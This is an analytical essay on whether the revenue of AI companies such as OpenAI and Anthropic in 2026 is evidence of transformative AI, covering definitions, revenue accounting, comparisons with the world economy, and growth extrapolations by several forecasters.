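# Company revenue and economic output as evidence about transformative AI

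## What economic size is supposed to show about AI

Companies that build large AI models sell access to them, and some forecasters treat the revenue as evidence of how close AI is to transforming the economy. Two figures are central to the dispute over this evidence. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026), a newsletter piece for the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (the revenue of a recent month or quarter, scaled up to a year) grew 3.5-fold between the start of 2026 and August, to $105 billion. The two companies seem to hold most of the market for the most capable models. You and Bye also note that revenue of that order is around one-thousandth the size of the world economy.

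Some readers look at how fast AI revenue is growing. If frontier AI revenue keeps tripling every year, You and Bye calculate, it will reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. They call this calculation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast. They use it to argue that either the growth will slow within those six years or AI will have reshaped the economy. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives a more extreme figure, with Anthropic's revenue alone growing at an annualised 8,400%. Anthropic's revenue tripled in one quarter in early 2026, and the figure roughly assumes three more quarters like it.

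The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that if AI could do what human professionals do, customers would spend trillions of dollars a year on it. Because they spend far less, he concluded that the models are nowhere near as capable as human professionals. His conclusion is about what AI can do now, whereas the six-year sum is about where revenue might go, so both could be right.

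### Transformative AI and AGI

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which needed a way to describe the kind of AI it cared about. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which any one of these would satisfy:

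- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing some technology that then drives a transition of that size;
- AI that could do, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks behind most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages as of 2016;
- surveillance, weapons or other technology with AI at its centre that drives such a transition itself.

Only the wage condition refers to an economic quantity, and Karnofsky wrote even that one in terms of what the systems could do, whether or not anyone has yet paid for that work.

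People tend to underestimate how large a change Karnofsky meant. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, blamed this partly on talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. In his charts of six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, the change that followed the original industrial revolution was far larger than any around the Black Death or the two world wars. But a comparison with history is hard to test. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that, even with Karnofsky's examples, it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would be.

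Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy". Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes this wording and treats it as the standard definition. Cotra compares the acceleration to the rise in world output growth from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850. The world economy now grows at 2–3% a year, so a tenfold acceleration would bring growth to 20–30%, which *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives as her threshold. At those rates world output doubles in under four years.

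The tenfold acceleration in Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. A system could therefore meet the definition even if hardly anyone has deployed it and neither revenue nor output has changed much.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, as AI that can do about all the cognitive work people do. Dwarkesh uses a more specific test, the complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* also distinguishes AGI, which is defined by capabilities, from transformative AI, which is defined by effects on the world. AI could be either one without the other. Karnofsky imagined AI that greatly speeds up science but lacks many human abilities, so it would be transformative without being AGI. Kokotajlo imagined a human-level system that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It would not transform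 the economy much until its price fell or its abilities improved, and its owner might well report modest sales until then.

### Revenue and the quantities people set beside it

Revenue is what customers pay a company over some period, and profit is what remains after costs. Walmart (2026) reports revenue of $713 billion for its latest fiscal year and employs about 2.1 million people. *Walmart revenue rises by 4.7% in fiscal 2026* (Vimal, 2026) reports net income of $22.27 billion, which is about three cents on each dollar of revenue.

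Value added lies in between. It is a firm's sales minus what the firm buys from other firms. This equals what it pays its workers and the owners of its capital. Most of Walmart's revenue goes to suppliers. In the last quarter of fiscal 2026, its cost of sales was $143.61 billion, about three-quarters of its $190.65 billion revenue (Vimal, 2026, *Walmart FY26 revenue up 4.7%, unveils $30bn repurchase plan*). If the rest of the year was similar, Walmart's value added for the year was around $175 billion, minus whatever it paid other firms for electricity, advertising and so on.

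GDP is the sum of value added in an economy, and gross world product is the sum for the whole world, about $111 trillion a year according to a commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*. Economists add up value added because adding up sales would count the same goods several times. *How Big Are the Big Multinational Companies?* (De Grauwe and Camerman, 2002) illustrates this with steel wire. A steel company sells the wire to a tyre company, which sells tyres to Ford, which sells cars to the public. Adding the three companies' sales would count the wire three times. Dividing a company's revenue by GDP therefore overstates the company's share of the economy, because its revenue includes the value of what it bought from other firms.

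People have mistakenly compared company sales with GDP before. Around 2000, critics of globalisation often claimed that 51 of the world's 100 biggest economies were corporations, a "factoid" that the economist Quiggin (2003), in *Factoid watch*, called dodgy because it relied on this comparison. When De Grauwe and Camerman ranked companies by value added instead, 37 made the top hundred and only two the top fifty. Their numbers are rough because few companies published enough detail. They took the average ratio of value added to sales in a small sample of industrial firms, about 25%, and applied it to the other industrial firms, using 35% for services. Their figure of $67.7 billion for Wal-Mart in 2000 appears to be based on the 35% ratio, which is too high for a retailer, judging by the company's recent accounts.

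AI companies buy chips, electricity and rented computing from other firms, and much of what they sell is an input for somebody else's product. If a start-up buys access to a model from Anthropic and sells a coding tool built on it, adding the two revenues counts the access twice. For both reasons, the "one-thousandth" overstates how much of world output the AI companies themselves produce. But it also misses some of AI's benefits, including the extra output of firms that use AI well and the consumer surplus, which is the value users get beyond the price they pay. You and Bye leave the exact link between AI revenue and GDP open. For rough purposes, the mismatch may not matter much. If value added were only a quarter of revenue, as at an industrial firm in 2000, then with revenue tripling every year, value added would reach any given level about fifteen months after revenue did.

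Another measure is the wage bill, a group of workers' total annual pay. Dwarkesh puts the wage bill for knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, at tens of trillions of dollars. A commenter under *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* gives a figure of about $35 trillion, but attributes it to an AI's estimate. The wage bill is often used to measure AI's addressable market, which is what all possible buyers spend on work that a product could in principle take over, but it doesn't forecast revenue. If an employer pays someone $100,000 for a job and two AI companies compete to do it for $10,000, $100,000 of wages becomes $10,000 of AI revenue. Cheaper work may also lead people to buy more of it, which would raise AI revenue.

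A company's valuation, the price investors put on the whole company, depends on what they expect it to earn later. Kokotajlo thinks the market value of the leading AI projects is a much better proxy than world output. A commenter in the discussion under *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* uses valuation to test whether investors expect Anthropic's revenue growth to continue. Its revenue run rate went from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026, and three more years at that pace would bring it to about $9 trillion. Suppose investors would pay only one year's revenue for the company in 2029, and discount that by a steep 25% a year. Anthropic would still be worth $4.6 trillion today, but its actual valuation was under $1 trillion. So investors do not expect the trend to hold. However, a valuation averages over possible futures. On the same assumptions, a one-in-ten chance of the $9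 trillion would account for only $0.46 trillion of the valuation, so some investors could take the possibility quite seriously without this being apparent from the price.

### Would AGI bring huge revenue, or would huge revenue require AGI?

The debate tends to run two claims together:

- If AGI existed, AI revenue would be huge.
- If AI revenue is huge, AGI exists.

They sound alike, but either could be true while the other is false.

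The argument that AGI would bring huge revenue rests mostly on a comparison with hiring. Dwarkesh points out that companies hire people all the time, even though it is hard to tell in advance who is any good and a bad hire is expensive. A human-level AI worker would read a company's files in minutes, and a firm that liked one could start another copy. He expects such workers to spread through firms much faster than human recruits do. If he is right, revenue far below the wage bill is evidence that nobody is selling AGI today. The argument assumes that any AGI would already have been on sale, for less than a human worker costs, long enough for customers to respond. Kokotajlo describes a world in which rival superpowers keep their best AI off the market, and in that world low revenue would be very weak evidence against AGI.

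High revenue is evidence for AGI only if it would be hard to earn without AGI. Walmart takes in $713 billion without selling AGI. In a reply to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026), Yarrow Bouchard asked, "Can narrow AI not make a lot of money?" Another participant answered that language models differ from other products because they resemble AGI more as they become more useful, and that $10 trillion or more in revenue would be a strong sign of AGI. Bouchard could accept this and still hold that narrow AI can make a lot of money, since the two have very different sums in mind.

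Arguments from growth also assume that the growth will continue. If revenue can reach the size of the world economy only through AGI, then anyone confident that it will get there must already be confident that AGI will arrive, and extrapolating the curve gives them no further evidence.

### How much a revenue figure should move an opinion

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that transformative AI will have arrived by a certain date. They think AI revenue has a 90% chance of passing some level by then if transformative AI has arrived, and a 30% chance if it has not. When the date comes, revenue has passed that level.

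Imagine 100 such cases. Transformative AI has arrived in 20 of them, and revenue passes the level in 18 of those. It has not arrived in the other 80, and revenue passes the level in 24 of those. That makes 42 cases of high revenue, 18 of them with transformative AI, so the probability is now 18/42, or about 43%. In terms of odds:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = (20/80) × (90/30) = 3/4, which is a probability of about 43%

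Revenue falls short in 2 of the 20 cases with transformative AI and in 56 of the 80 without, so a shortfall lowers the probability of transformative AI from 20% to 2/58, or about 3%. With these numbers a shortfall is stronger evidence than success, because it divides the odds by seven while success multiplies them by three. The observer can make high revenue more convincing only by picking a level that AI would seldom reach without being transformative. If 3% of the cases without transformative AI passed the level, instead of 30%, passing it would raise the probability from 20% to 88%.

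Most of the disagreement is about what should replace the 90% and the 30%, and whether revenue will reach the level at all. Schubert thinks a reasonable extrapolation of the revenue trend is perhaps the most direct evidence that AI will make up much of the economy in ten years. Dwarkesh thinks AI close to human ability would already be earning trillions, so today's revenue shows how much the models still lack. Bouchard thinks the revenue so far is just as compatible with an investment bubble, or with useful narrow AI that doesn't lead anywhere close to AGI. Kokotajlo thinks humans could lose control of the future to AI years before growth in world output speeds up, in which case anyone watching the economic totals would find out too late.

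## How large AI revenue is in late 2026, and how it is counted

Until October 2026, outsiders mostly had to judge AI revenue from leaks and from figures that companies chose to announce. That month Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus a company must publish before it sells shares to the American public, and in November it added accounts for another quarter. Its revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile that draws on the filings. Press accounts agree. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives $16.29 billion for the first half of the year, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter, which leaves $4.73 billion for the first. Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion.

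OpenAI has published no such accounts, so its figures are unaudited and come mostly from unnamed people. The newest figure is annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Its recognised revenue, the amount a company books for a period that has ended, was $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

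Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion on September 30 and $81 billion a month later, according to company disclosures reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives about $131 billion. The two companies' figures are a month apart, so the total at the end of November was probably a little different.

The best series for earlier years, used by You and Bye, shows the two companies' combined run rate rising from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Epoch AI builds its revenue data by converting company disclosures and media reports into annualised figures, and warns that the reports may be wrong about amounts or dates. The series is good enough to show a fifty-fold rise since the start of 2024, but less reliable for comparing one quarter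 with the next.

Exponential View, a technology research newsletter, estimated the run rate of the whole generative AI industry at about $175 billion in June. You and Bye estimated the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $55 billion at the end of March, and the time to the next doubling at around four months. At that pace, the two companies would have reached about $90 billion at the end of June, or about half the industry total. Every other company that mainly develops models had revenue below $1 billion a year when last reported, so most of the other half presumably went to large technology companies and to firms that build products on other companies' models.

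### Who pays, and whether the sales cover their costs

About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and the rest came from subscriptions. Sacra counts more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and they accounted for 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers accounted for the remainder. The five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue over the nine months. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. Anthropic will lose some of that revenue if it enforces the policies strictly.

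Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, three times its revenue, but about $94 billion of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When the company's value rises, the shares it may have to give noteholders are worth more, and accountants record the increase as a loss. Anthropic's operating loss, which excludes this charge, was $1.3 billion. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

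OpenAI, by contrast, had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue for the quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Much of a model company's spending goes on developing future models, so the loss doesn't prove that OpenAI sells its current models below cost. Still, revenue shows only that customers think a product is worth its price. If investors' money is keeping the price low, some of the demand may disappear when the company has to charge more.

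Price cuts, by contrast, make revenue grow more slowly than usage, because customers pay less for the same work. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third.

### Run rate and recognised revenue

On September 30, 2026, there were three defensible answers to how large Anthropic's annual revenue was:

- $35 billion, the revenue it had actually booked over the previous twelve months;
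- $68 billion, its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four;
- $71 billion, the run rate it announced for that date.

The first figure is half the third because it includes months in which the company was much smaller. Anthropic booked $4.585 billion in 2025, $2.545 billion of it in the first nine months, which leaves about $2 billion for the last quarter. Adding the $33.2 billion from the first nine months of 2026 gives the $35 billion.

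Anthropic's run rate looks like a fair measure of how fast it was earning revenue from July to September. The run rate was about $65 billion at the end of July and $71 billion at the end of September. If these figures are a month's revenue multiplied by twelve, the company took in $5.4 billion in July and $5.9 billion in September. If August was halfway between, the quarter's revenue comes to $17.0 billion, which matches what Anthropic booked.

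Anthropic's revenue over the next year will be higher or lower than its $71 billion run rate depending on whether its growth lasts. Customers who pay by usage can stop at any time. On the same date, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet booked, about a fifth of the run rate. The rest depends on customers continuing to buy.

OpenAI's measure adds the revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent product usage. The result was about $50 billion at the end of September, while third-quarter revenue of $10 billion would be $40 billion over a year. Growth within the quarter explains nearly all of the difference. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% from the second quarter to the third. At a steady rate of growth, the pace on the last day of the quarter would be about 1.2 times the quarter's average, or $48 billion a year.

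OpenAI and Anthropic measure revenue differently, which has already led investors to make one large mistake. In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). The correct figure was about $50 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). OpenAI had told investors that revenue had grown by 70%, and they applied this growth to a $40 billion base for August, which they had estimated using methods suited to Anthropic. If the 70% referred to OpenAI's annualised revenue, the correct base was about $29 billion. The $20 billion error was larger than OpenAI's entire run rate of $13 billion a year earlier.

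The choice of measure also changes how expensive the companies look. Anthropic's share offering in November valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is about 43 times its revenue over the twelve months to September, but under 19 times its October run rate.

### Sales through cloud platforms

Many businesses buy access to AI models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which already supply their computing. The customer pays the platform, which splits the money with the model company. Of the two leading model companies, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives (You and Bye).

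Suppose a customer spends $100 on a model and the platform keeps $20. Anthropic would book $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, while OpenAI would book $80 of revenue. Both end up with $80, so the accounting doesn't affect profit, but it makes Anthropic's reported revenue 25% higher for the same sale.

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud platforms, according to Nolan, so the difference could be substantial. To put Anthropic on OpenAI's method:

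comparable revenue = reported revenue × (1 − s × c)

Here s is the share of sales made through the platforms, and c is the share of each of those sales that the platforms keep. If s is one half and the run rate follows the same accounting as the quarterly revenue, Anthropic's $81 billion becomes $73 billion if the platforms keep 20%, and $61 billion if they keep 50%. The platforms would have to keep more than three-quarters of each sale for Anthropic to fall to OpenAI's $50 billion, so Anthropic is very likely the larger company under either method.

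The combined figure of $131 billion adds one company's sales at full price to the other's sales after the platforms have taken their share. It therefore understates what customers spend on the two companies' models, because some spending on OpenAI's models appears only in the platforms' accounts, and overstates what the two companies receive. Growth rates are less affected. If the share of sales made through the platforms and the share the platforms keep both stay the same, reported revenue and comparable revenue grow at the same rate.

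### Resale, computing and chips

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that most of Anthropic's revenue came through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, or from companies that used the models in their own products. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, was one such customer until it moved much of its spending to OpenAI. When a company like Spellbook sells a product, part of what its customers pay goes to the model company, then to a data centre owner, and then to a chip maker.

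An invented example shows how quickly the totals inflate. Lawyers pay a software firm $100, and the firm pays Anthropic $40 for the model. Anthropic spends $23 of that on computing, which is its actual proportion in the third quarter, and the data centre's owner spends $12 on chips. The four companies report revenue of $175 between them, although the lawyers spent only $100. Adding up value added avoids the problem:

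(100 − 40) + (40 − 23) + (23 − 12) + 12 = 100

The combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic includes little double counting, since neither company's main business is reselling the other's models. Adding software firms, cloud platforms or chip makers to get a total for "the AI industry" counts some revenue more than once. Exponential View removed the duplicates from its $175 billion estimate, so that figure is safer to compare with other industries than a simple sum of company reports.

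The same calculation gives a rough estimate of Anthropic's own contribution to output. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue. Subtracting this from revenue leaves about $7.1 billion, before deducting what the company paid other firms for everything else. At that rate, its value added would be at most about $28 billion a year, compared with a revenue run rate of $71 billion at the quarter's end. This estimate treats all the computing as bought from outside, so it would be somewhat too low if Anthropic owned much of the equipment. The computing is also output, but other companies produce it.

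Chip sales are also flawed as evidence because they depend on what AI companies expect to sell later. Anthropic has committed to about $900.9 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing. NDTV Profit reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 30, almost exactly Anthropic's run rate on that date. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. A chip maker's revenue can therefore rise quickly on these plans before any user has paid for the resulting AI, and it would fall if the plans proved too optimistic.

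Some of the money also flows back and forth between Anthropic and its suppliers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, counts at least $269 billion of computing that Anthropic has agreed to buy from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models. Google, Broadcom, AMD and others planned to invest a combined $26 billion in Anthropic around the time of its share offering. Anthropic can spend a supplier's investment on that supplier's products, which raises the supplier's revenue but not Anthropic's, unless the supplier also buys Anthropic's models.

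### Beside the largest companies and economies

The table compares both the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic and Exponential View's June estimate for all generative AI with much larger totals. The gross world product figure comes from the World Bank, as cited in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and is better than the commenter's $111 trillion. The entries for Amazon, Alphabet and US GDP are round numbers, included for scale.

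| Compared with | Size | OpenAI and Anthropic ($131 billion) | All generative AI ($175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart's revenue, fiscal 2026 | $713 billion | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon's revenue, 2025 | about $720 billion | 18% | 24% |
| Alphabet's revenue, 2025 | about $400 billion | 33% | 44% |
| US GDP, 2025 | about $31 trillion | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Knowledge work in 2025, Anthropic's estimate | over $40 trillion | under 0.33% | under 0.44% |
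| Gross world product, 2025 | $118 trillion | 0.11% | 0.15% |

The two AI companies' combined revenue is already a third of that of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but it equals only about 0.11% of world output. Walmart's revenue equals only 0.6%, so a company can be among the largest ever and still be tiny compared with the world economy. The last column overlaps with the companies in the table because Amazon and Alphabet also sell generative AI. The percentages in the GDP rows compare sizes and are not shares of output.

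Using booked revenue instead of run rates would roughly halve the percentages for OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic booked $35 billion over the twelve months to September. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which implies about $35 billion for 2026. Together, the two companies' revenue is about $70 billion, or 0.06% of world output. The halving matters a good deal to an investor. If a forecaster expects revenue to triple every year, though, it delays any milestone by less than eight months.

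The $40 trillion figure needs more care than the others. Anthropic's prospectus gives it as the economic value of the work that knowledge workers did in 2025. Companies going public often estimate the size of their market, but they usually start from something people already buy. Airbnb, for example, reached $3.4 trillion by counting spending on short stays, long stays and experiences. Anthropic started from the value of work that AI might do or help with, and Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* notes that such a total is harder to verify. Anthropic described its near-term opportunity as making these workers more productive, so most of the $40 trillion would still go to them and their employers. Dwarkesh's argument relies on the total wage bill, which may also differ from the value of the work.

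## The view that revenue growth points to transformative AI within years

Early in 2026 Thomas Larsen, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gave a short argument for expecting AGI by the end of 2028. It has two premises:

- Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years, stood at $10 billion a year at the end of 2025, and may keep growing at that rate.
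- When AGI arrives, the leading AI company will have revenue of between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.

If the first premise is true, Anthropic's revenue reaches $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028. If the second premise is also true, AGI arrives between those dates.

Larsen defines AGI as AI so useful for AI research that the research would slow down more without the AIs than without the humans. This is narrower than AI that can do about all the cognitive work people do. He thinks the argument works for any reasonable definition. Under his, though, a company could build AGI and use it only internally, so its revenue might not be especially high at the time.

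### How well the premises hold up

Larsen calls the first premise dubious. He expects revenue growth to slow but doesn't know when, and he can imagine it continuing until AGI. One early reply pointed out that Anthropic's computing power only about triples each year, so tenfold revenue growth would require the company to earn much more from each chip.

The record up to the end of 2025 supports the premise. The $10 billion figure is a run rate, which You and Bye put at $9 billion. Anthropic booked only half as much revenue over the year, but booked revenue grew just as fast. Mint reports that it rose 1,089% from 2024, or nearly twelvefold. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of the same period in 2025.

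Anthropic spent most of 2026 ahead of Larsen's line, but its lead fell from 70% at the end of July to 19% at the end of October. Tenfold growth from $10 billion would have brought the run rate to $38 billion in July and $68 billion in October, but the actual figures were about $65 billion and $81 billion. To reach $100 billion by the end of December, Anthropic has to grow 11% a month. It grew 14% in October but less than 5% a month in August and September.

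Larsen is more confident in the second premise. He finds it hard to say what benchmark score or amount of computing would correspond to AGI, whereas revenue reflects what AI does in the world. But his range is very wide, and he gives quite different reasons for its lower and upper ends.

Larsen chose $100 billion as the lower end because he thought AGI in 2026 was unlikely. He had therefore already assumed the earliest date in his conclusion, and only the later date is new information. One critic thought $100 billion was far too low, since Walmart and Toyota both have several times that revenue, and proposed at least $1 trillion. That change would narrow Larsen's window to 2028.

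The upper end rests on an economic argument. A company with revenue of $10 trillion would take in nearly a tenth of today's world output. Larsen assumed that the whole AI industry would then be at 50–100% of world output, and that AI capable of earning so much would probably be AGI. His assumed ratio of the industry's size to the company's looks too high, because in June 2026 the generative AI industry was only about three times the size of Anthropic. At that ratio, a $10 trillion company would belong to a $30 trillion industry, about a quarter of world output. That is still most of the $40 trillion that Anthropic gives as the value of all knowledge work, but an industry of that size could more plausibly be built on AI that is very good at some kinds of work and poor at others.

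### How the dates depend on the growth rate

If revenue grows by the same factor every year, the time it takes to reach a target is:

time in years = ln(target ÷ present revenue) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion gives an annual run rate of $68 billion. Revenue would have to grow 14.7-fold to reach $1 trillion. If it grows tenfold each year, that takes ln(14.7) ÷ ln(10) = 2.69 ÷ 2.30, or 1.2 years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

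The table gives the results for three growth rates. The middle one is Anthropic's latest quarterly growth continued for a year. Revenue rose by 47% from the second quarter to the third, according to figures in Financial Express, and four such rises would multiply it by 4.6. The dates are counted from mid-August 2026, the middle of the third quarter.

| Yearly growth | Time to $1 trillion | Time to $10 trillion |
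|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.2 years (late 2027) | 2.2 years (late 2028) |
| 4.6x | 1.8 years (mid-2028) | 3.3 years (late 2029) |
| 2x | 3.9 years (mid-2030) | 7.2 years (late 2033) |

The projected dates depend far more on the growth rate than on current revenue. Halving current revenue delays every date in the 4.6x row by only about five months, while lowering annual growth from 4.6x to 2x delays the date revenue reaches $10 trillion by almost four years. Larsen's hundredfold range for revenue at AGI also spans only two years when revenue grows tenfold a year, but it would span more than six and a half years if revenue doubled each year.

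It is hard to say which row Anthropic is in. Its run rate grew at a pace of 2.4x a year between the end of July and the end of October, but at closer to 4.9x a year in October alone. Three months of figures, one of them from press reports, are not enough to tell which pace is the better guide.

The formula also assumes that growth never slows. You and Bye describe a more usual pattern for technology companies, with growth falling from 3x a year to 2x, then to 50%, and then to the 20–30% of today's large, mature companies. If Anthropic spent a year at each of the first three rates and then grew by 25% a year, its revenue would reach $1 trillion in about five years and $10 trillion in the early 2040s.

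Another weakness of Larsen's calculation is that it follows only one company. Some of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with OpenAI, which was larger until 2026. If Anthropic alone kept growing tenfold a year, its revenue would be $1 trillion at the end of 2027, compared with about $250 billion projected for OpenAI, and $10 trillion a year later, compared with $800 billion. OpenAI would then do better to rent its computing power to Anthropic than to use it.

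You and Bye avoid this problem by adding the two companies' revenues together. If the combined revenue triples each year, it grows from August's $105 billion to the present size of the world economy in 6.4 years. This is their "very naive" estimate of six years. Starting from the latest combined figure of $131 billion, it reaches $10 trillion in about four years, in late 2030. This is two years later than Larsen's date, and the $10 trillion would be split between the two companies.

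### Whether sceptics bear the burden of proof

Schubert makes a more cautious claim about the same revenue. He asks whether human-level AI could arrive within the next few decades, and he addresses people who distrust speculative arguments and want clear empirical trends. He thinks these people once had good reason to dismiss short timelines but now have much less, because of the revenue.

He compares revenue with two earlier forecasting methods. Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" report compared the computing used to train AI with estimates of the computing done by the human brain, and arrived at a median date of about 2052 for transformative AI. That date depends on the analogy with the brain, and it shifts by decades depending on whether training an AI is more like one person's lifetime of learning or the whole of evolution. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures the length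 of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. This requires fewer assumptions, but METR's tasks are much better defined than the work in real jobs.

Schubert thinks revenue depends less on theory than either of the other two. Customers pay for AI that they use in their work, and he doesn't think it is cautious to assume that daily users are wrong about a product's value. He finds talk of a bubble more persuasive when it is about investments and valuations than when it is about revenue. He concludes that anyone who expects very long timelines must also expect revenue growth to slow dramatically, and that the burden of proof is on them.

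Schubert is right that measuring revenue takes little theory, but extrapolating it takes more. Yarrow Bouchard objected that a trend is no guide to the future unless one knows its cause, and called extrapolation without that knowledge "mysticism". An accelerating car will not go on to exceed the speed of light, and investors can't make money simply by buying whichever shares have risen for three years.

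Another trend is that fast-growing companies tend to slow down as they get large, and it rests on many more cases than the growth of two AI companies. A cautious forecaster could just as reasonably start from this trend and ask the optimists for proof. But applied strictly, it would rule out AI ever transforming the economy, because no start-up's revenue has ever grown to the size of world output. Neither trend is enough to predict whether AI will transform the economy without some view about what AI will be able to do.

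A tenth of present world output is $11.8 trillion, or 90 times the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their revenue would reach that level in ten years if it grew by an average of 57% a year. Sceptics need growth to slow to an average of less than about 21% a year, which would keep revenue below that level until the end of 2050.

Growth of 21% is a dramatic slowdown from the past three years, as Schubert says, but it is ordinary for a large technology company. The sceptical view is difficult to defend because it requires the slowdown to come soon. If revenue first triples annually for two more years, growth over the remaining 22 years must average less than 11%.

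Many experts disagree with Schubert. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, even if AI surpassed the best humans in research, coding and leadership by 2030. Schubert gives this less weight than the trends because he doubts that the economists had thought much about the question or fully taken in the scenario. He may be right, but they were estimating how much very capable AI would raise output, and revenue doesn't settle that question.

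### Tying revenue to capability

One answer to Bouchard is that revenue grows because the models improve. In that case, revenue should follow their ability more closely than it follows the calendar. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use this idea to forecast the automated coder, the point at which the leading AI company would sooner lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Their method has four steps:

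1. Fit a curve that gives the leading AI developer's annualised revenue for each score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.
2. Guess how much revenue that company will have when it has just built an automated coder.
3. Find the ECI score at which the curve reaches that revenue.
4. Use a wider model of AI progress to estimate when AI will reach that score.

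So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points of ECI:

revenue = present revenue × 10^(ECI points gained ÷ 15)

The AI Futures Project puts the current rise in the ECI at 15 points a year, so for now the curve gives the same tenfold yearly growth that Larsen used. The two methods give different forecasts if AI progress changes speed. Under the curve, revenue would grow only 4.6x a year if slower data centre construction cut progress to 10 points a year, and more than tenfold if AI began to speed up AI research.

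Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead don't rely on the fitted curve alone, because revenue also depends on how much of its computing a company uses to serve customers and on its profit on each sale. Even with those held constant, the relationship may not be exponential. They expect Anthropic's growth to slow soon and use 5–7x a year as their median for current growth. At 15 points a year, revenue then rises tenfold for every 18 to 21 points.

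The guess in step 2 has a large effect on the answer. Suppose, for example, that the automated coder arrives when the leading company earns $1 trillion. Starting from $68 billion and growing 6x a year, the company gets there after about 22 ECI points, or 1.5 years. If the right figure is $10 trillion, it needs about 42 points, or 2.8 years.

This is the main reason the three forecasters give more weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies. They assume that the extra speed, uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2x, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20x. The extra speed therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Using the 32x threshold from the group's full model adds less than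 four months, whereas raising the revenue target from $1 trillion to $10 trillion added 15 months.

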